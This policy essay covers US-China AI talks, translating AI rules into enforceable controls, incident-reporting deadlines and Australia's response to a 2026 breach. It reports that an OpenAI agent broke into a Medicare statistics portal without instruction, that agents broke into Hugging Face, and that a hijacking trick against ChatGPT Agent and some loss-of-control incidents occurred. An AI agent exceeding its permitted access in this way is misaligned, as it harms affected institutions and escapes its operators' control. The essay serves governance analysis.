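At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a November speech in which Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. None of these measures limits how much AI training either country may do.

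The incident channel needs very little verification, so it is a sensible place to start. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo thinks each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on which ones to pass on. If an AI agent broke into a foreign hospital's computers, the hospital might notice and could complain if no warning came. But an accident inside a company's own network could stay secret unless somebody there reported it.

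After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. An outside observer can't check whether either army keeps this promise, because a missile looks the same whether an officer or a program chose its target. Even an inspector who read the software couldn't be sure the army wouldn't change it the next day. The promise may still influence how each army trains its officers and buys its weapons.

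### Whether verification is the main obstacle

Some experts think the US and Chinese governments have little wish to limit themselves, so better inspections would change nothing. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing.

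Trump's statements support this view. In July, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* suggested that his administration's opposition to international AI governance might be softening. At the Shenzhen summit, however, he rejected any global regulation that could restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for the United States and China to address security risks together. Xi gives up less by taking his position, since a country that is behind has more to gain from a limit on the country ahead.

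American chip policy also makes an agreement harder to reach. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the new export controls as part of a worsening dispute. A Chinese company that held smuggled chips would incriminate itself by listing them in an international directory. The two governments would probably have to offer an amnesty, or legal access to some chips in return for monitoring. Shavit suggests that good verification could replace broad export bans in this way, as do Baker and colleagues.

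*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries mathematically, and in it costs and benefits matter as much as technology. The pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than it gains from cooperating. Even cheap, perfect inspections won't persuade a government that sees no gain. Gan also finds that a pause becomes less stable as the stock of chips grows, because a country that cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner and leaves the other less time to respond. Cheaper monitoring makes the pause last longer in the model, although the durations depend heavily on Gan's assumptions.

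The doubters are probably right about the present. Neither government has asked for a training limit whose only obstacle is poor verification. But governments' attitudes can change faster than hardware. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated quickly. Ansari notes that chips that can count their own operations would take years to introduce. If an AI disaster persuaded both governments to agree on a limit next year, they would have to rely mostly on spies, whistleblowers and inspectors who can count chips but can't tell what the chips have done.

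## How security engineers and policymakers turn a rule into something that can be carried out

In an emergency, governments can use only methods prepared beforehand. Preparing them means translating a law's aims into instructions that engineers can follow and inspectors can check. Reuel and colleagues call this operationalization and count it among the open problems of technical AI governance. It requires people who know what the law allows and people who know how the systems work, and few people know both.

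### From legal text to working control

Suppose a legislature wants a rule that a provider may offer abilities above level X only to vetted defenders and must be able to withdraw those abilities within 24 hours.

Legislators first have to state which harm the rule should prevent. They might want to stop strangers from using a hosted model to break into hospitals that haven't patched their software. Intelligence agencies can tell them which attackers are active, and the provider's security engineers which steps of an attack the model makes easier. That choice of harm shapes the rest of the rule. If the legislators worried mainly about spies stealing the model, they would need a security standard for the weights instead of a scheme for vetting users.

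Next, officials and engineers identify the control point, which in this case is the account systems of the provider and every reseller. The engineers know how the provider's account system sets permissions and which cloud companies resell the model, while the officials know which of those companies they can legally command.

"Level X" then has to become a measurement. Outside evaluators can propose a test, but the regulator has to decide how much risk to accept, because that isn't a technical question. The test must fix the number of attempts as well as the tasks. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model honestly and put it on opposite sides of the line if they allowed different numbers of attempts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, informally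 described the scope of the June order on testing before release. He wrote on X that the framework was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Engineers can guess the drafters' intent from this description, but they can't work out where the line is.

Security engineers and policymakers should agree on the evidence before anyone needs it. Engineers know what their systems record and when they delete it, while lawyers know what a court will accept. If a provider deletes its access logs after seven days, an inspector who arrives in the second week can't establish when the provider withdrew access.

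The regulator also sets tolerances and deadlines, using error rates evaluators have measured and costs the provider has estimated. The 24 hours could start when an official sends the order, when it arrives, or when the provider confirms that it is genuine. A deadline in days also needs to specify calendar or business days. Sacks said lawyers had advised him that the 30 days in the June order were calendar days; 30 business days would be six weeks.

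Security engineers and policymakers then rehearse the process. An official sends a drill order at an hour the provider doesn't know in advance. The provider removes the abilities from a set of test accounts, and the official checks whether those accounts can still use them through the provider or any reseller. A drill like this takes little effort and can reveal problems, such as a contact address that nobody reads at weekends.

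Somebody must also revise the rule, because models and tests change faster than statutes. The legislature can put the duty in the statute and leave the test and the value of X to a technical annex, which the regulator updates every year. This gives unelected officials more power, so the statute should require them to consult before making each change and to publish the change.

For the invented rule, the result might look like this.

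| Clause | Control | Evidence | Who holds it | Likely failure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Abilities above level X" | A named test with fixed tools, attempts and budget | Test scripts and transcripts | Provider, with a copy at the evaluator | Somebody finds a better way to prompt a model that scored below X | Restrict the ability until a retest |
| "only" | A permission check and filters on every request | Answers to test requests from ordinary accounts | Evaluator and provider | A jailbreak gives the public the same ability | Tighten the filter at once and report the change |
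| "vetted" | Identity checks before the provider opens the tier | Application records and decisions | Provider or its identity contractor | A member lends the account or a thief takes it | Suspend the account and vet the member again |
| "defenders" | Proof of defensive work | Accreditations and client references | Applicant and the issuing bodies | An impostor gathers real credentials, or an honest small firm has none | Start with a lower tier, and allow an outside appeal |
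| "withdrawable" | A switch at the provider and every reseller | Drill records and failed test requests | Provider and resellers | A fallback setting still leads to the model | Order each reseller directly to block it |
| "within 24 hours" | A staffed contact point that can authenticate orders | Times of receipt and of the last successful request | Regulator and provider | The order arrives when nobody is on duty | Call a second contact |

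Since a provider can't check intentions, a drafter could replace the word "defenders" with published categories, such as maintainers of widely used software and operators of hospitals. The provider should also be able to switch off the restricted abilities without shutting down the whole model. Then, if it can't sort its users into these categories in time, it can switch those abilities off for everyone while ordinary customers keep using the model.

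### What the existing channels have produced

Companies and governments already do some of this work together, mostly without a law that requires it.

The testing agreements have produced the clearest results. In August 2024 the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release, and the UK's AISI works with both companies too. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take control of its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Such agreements work well when testers can give engineers a specific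 fault to reproduce, but less well when testers find that a model shouldn't be released yet, because neither institute can make a company wait.

Standards bodies work more slowly but write for many companies at once. In August 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, proposed adapting its long-standing catalogue of computer security controls to AI systems, including agents. Security teams already use the catalogue, so they could build on existing work. NIST's guidance is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. European standards have more legal effect, because a company that follows a harmonized standard is presumed under EU law to meet the matching part of the AI Act. The European Commission requested these standards in 2023, but CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025.

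For general-purpose models, the EU relied on a code of practice instead. Independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 participants could comment. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025 after three drafts, about two months late and three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Even after this consultation, the code leaves open what counts as "appropriate" access for evaluators but gives exact deadlines for reporting serious incidents, perhaps because companies and officials can agree on a number of days more easily than on who may see the weights.

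Developers also coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company could use this channel to warn its competitors about a jailbreak within hours. Outsiders can't judge how often that happens, because the members share the information in confidence.

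#### Gold Eagle

The June order on testing also required the newest channel, a clearinghouse for software flaws called Gold Eagle. The Treasury had 30 days to form it, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), and the White House announced it on 14 July, 42 days after the order. An official quoted in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from wasting effort on the same flaws. Engineers from government and industry would confirm each flaw, decide which were most urgent and fix them.

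The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* cites a count by Google's threat researchers that shows monthly disclosures of security flaws rising from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. When OpenAI searched the Linux kernel, its agents proposed 2,308 flaws but could reproduce only 1,724, so if OpenAI had sent the maintainers every report, a quarter would have been unconfirmed. The search cost about $1.2 million, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

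Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified who would run the initiative day to day, how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, or how it would protect sensitive data. The last omission is the most worrying, because a list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure would be very valuable to attackers. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown but the scheme could help organizations decide what to patch first.

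Senator Mark Warner objected in June that a voluntary scheme would put the banking system at risk, according to FedScoop. Compulsory membership would bring in more reports and might reveal flaws that companies would rather hide, but it wouldn't by itself supply more people to write and install patches.

### Telling a government about an incident

An incident report is useful only if the right facts reach the right person in time. Australia found in 2026 that this process can fail at many points.

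On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

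| Dates in 2026 | What happened | Days | What could shorten the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old runs, and documented it by 12 August | 54 | Monitoring agents as they work |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | 29 | A reporting deadline |
| 10 to 15 September | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | 5 | A staffed contact point |
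| 15 to 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute | 4 | A rule on whom agencies must tell |

OpenAI emailed its warning at 2:42 am to an address for tips from the public. Security staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They later rated the incident "low" in impact. That rating is defensible for a breach that exposed no patient records, but it doesn't account for an AI agent breaking into a government system without being told to. An agency that grades incidents only by the data lost will keep being slow to escalate such cases. The AI Safety Institute heard about this one after a member of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told the institute.

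#### Seventy-two hours or fifteen days

New York's RAISE Act will, from 1 January 2027, give large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days, according to The Paypers. California shortens this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code's deadlines also depend on the harm and include two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

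Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have required a warning by 15 August, 26 days before the actual one, and a 15-day rule would have required it by 27 August, 14 days before. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice. A deadline that starts on discovery may also discourage a company from looking.

California's law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. It defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, and the report would have gone to Californian officials rather than Australian ones. The definition of an incident and the choice of recipient therefore matter at least as much as the number of hours allowed for reporting.

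A company that must report within three days may get things wrong because it has had little time to investigate. The EU code therefore calls for a brief initial report, followed by updates and a final version. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Since the law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, that is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and bad publicity may be the stronger incentive.

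Without a legal duty to disclose incidents, companies take much longer to do so. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the security company Manifold counted 59 public incidents in which AI agents did harm that their operators hadn't intended. The median delay from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version. A regulator needs those details to find out who else is running the same model.

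Even the number of incidents is disputed. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges 80 incidents involving a "loss of control" at that company alone, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Manifold, which counted only public reports, found 59 across the whole industry. The two figures also use different definitions of an incident, and no common definition exists.

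### Australia's response

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had ordered after the breach. They include time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions) and of break-ins by agents, and exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes proposals for criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI regulation and a new offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the reviewers asked officials to consider reporting rules, and that the recommendations themselves create no duty.

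The government went further in a separate announcement that day, promising mandatory rules for companies with the most advanced models. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, "rapidly" notify the government of incidents, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce the duties, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

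Australia has identified the harm and decided who should prevent it, but it has not yet defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly". A reporting law is easier for companies to support before these terms are defined. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome such a law, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone.

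The hardest choice is what the government may do with a report. A company that expects prosecutors to read its report will have lawyers write it, which delays it. A parliamentary committee therefore recommended wider "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities can use the information against the company that disclosed it. Australia's Department of Home Affairs' *Appendix B status of Horizon 1 initiatives* records that officials worked with industry on options for a "no fault, no liability" duty to report ransomware, which parliament included in the Cyber Security Act 2024.

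If the law protects reports, a company could escape punishment for a reckless act by reporting it. Legislators can limit this by protecting the contents of a report but not the conduct it describes, so that investigators may still prosecute with evidence they find independently. Legislators could also withdraw the protection from late reports. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI's email of 10 September would not have qualified for protection.

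### Why rules fail, and some remedies

Governments often keep the criteria secret. The US government has not published its framework for testing models, the White House declined to name Gold Eagle's participants, and the Australian government has withheld the full text of its review, apparently for national security reasons. Officials have good reason to hide test questions and unrepaired flaws, but these reasons usually expire or apply only to parts of a document. Security researchers already set deadlines after which they disclose the flaws they find. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for flaws that AI discovers, which lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of them first. A government could similarly release the reasons for each decision after a fixed period, and publish the thresholds that De Mooy asked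 for without revealing the test questions.

Some orders also lack the technical detail needed to carry them out, as the one Anthropic received in June did. A government facing an attack can't hold a three-month consultation, so a rough order is excusable, but officials can prepare a template in advance. CISA's public catalogue for federal agencies lists individual flaws that attackers have already exploited, with a date by which agencies must deal with each one. An agency can tell from each entry exactly what to do and when it has finished. An emergency order about a model could specify the product, abilities and users it covers and how much error it tolerates, and lapse after a few days unless officials replace it with a fuller one.

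Other rules demand proof that no test can provide, such as proof that a model has no hidden aims. Australia's proposed offence avoids this mistake, because a company would be guilty only if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent the harm. But engineers can't measure "reasonable". Until courts have decided some cases, a standards body could list steps that count, such as isolating agents during tests and reviewing their logs within a week. Companies would then know what to do, although some would do only what is on the list.

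Governments also depend on the expertise of the companies they regulate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes security duties for developers, companies that host models, and users, along with stronger public institutions. OpenAI's engineers know which of their controls failed when their agents broke into Hugging Face, so regulators should ask them. But OpenAI also benefits if the law requires what it already does and its competitors don't. Regulators can at least check what a company tells them. After the Medicare breach, Services Australia searched its own logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI hadn't mentioned in its email.

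Two states and OpenAI are trying to build independent expertise. New York has opened a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced models and help review companies' safety frameworks, with $55 million in donations and capital. Illinois will require independent audits from 2027. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised that, when an evaluation requires it, they can access source code, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Most evaluators had much less access before, but OpenAI chose all four, and ITPro reports that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

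Australia's regulator cannot do much until the country has people who can test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for anyone who does this work. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive asked. AI companies can pay them far more than a public institute can, so a country of Australia's size might do better to share testers with its allies than to build a full team alone.
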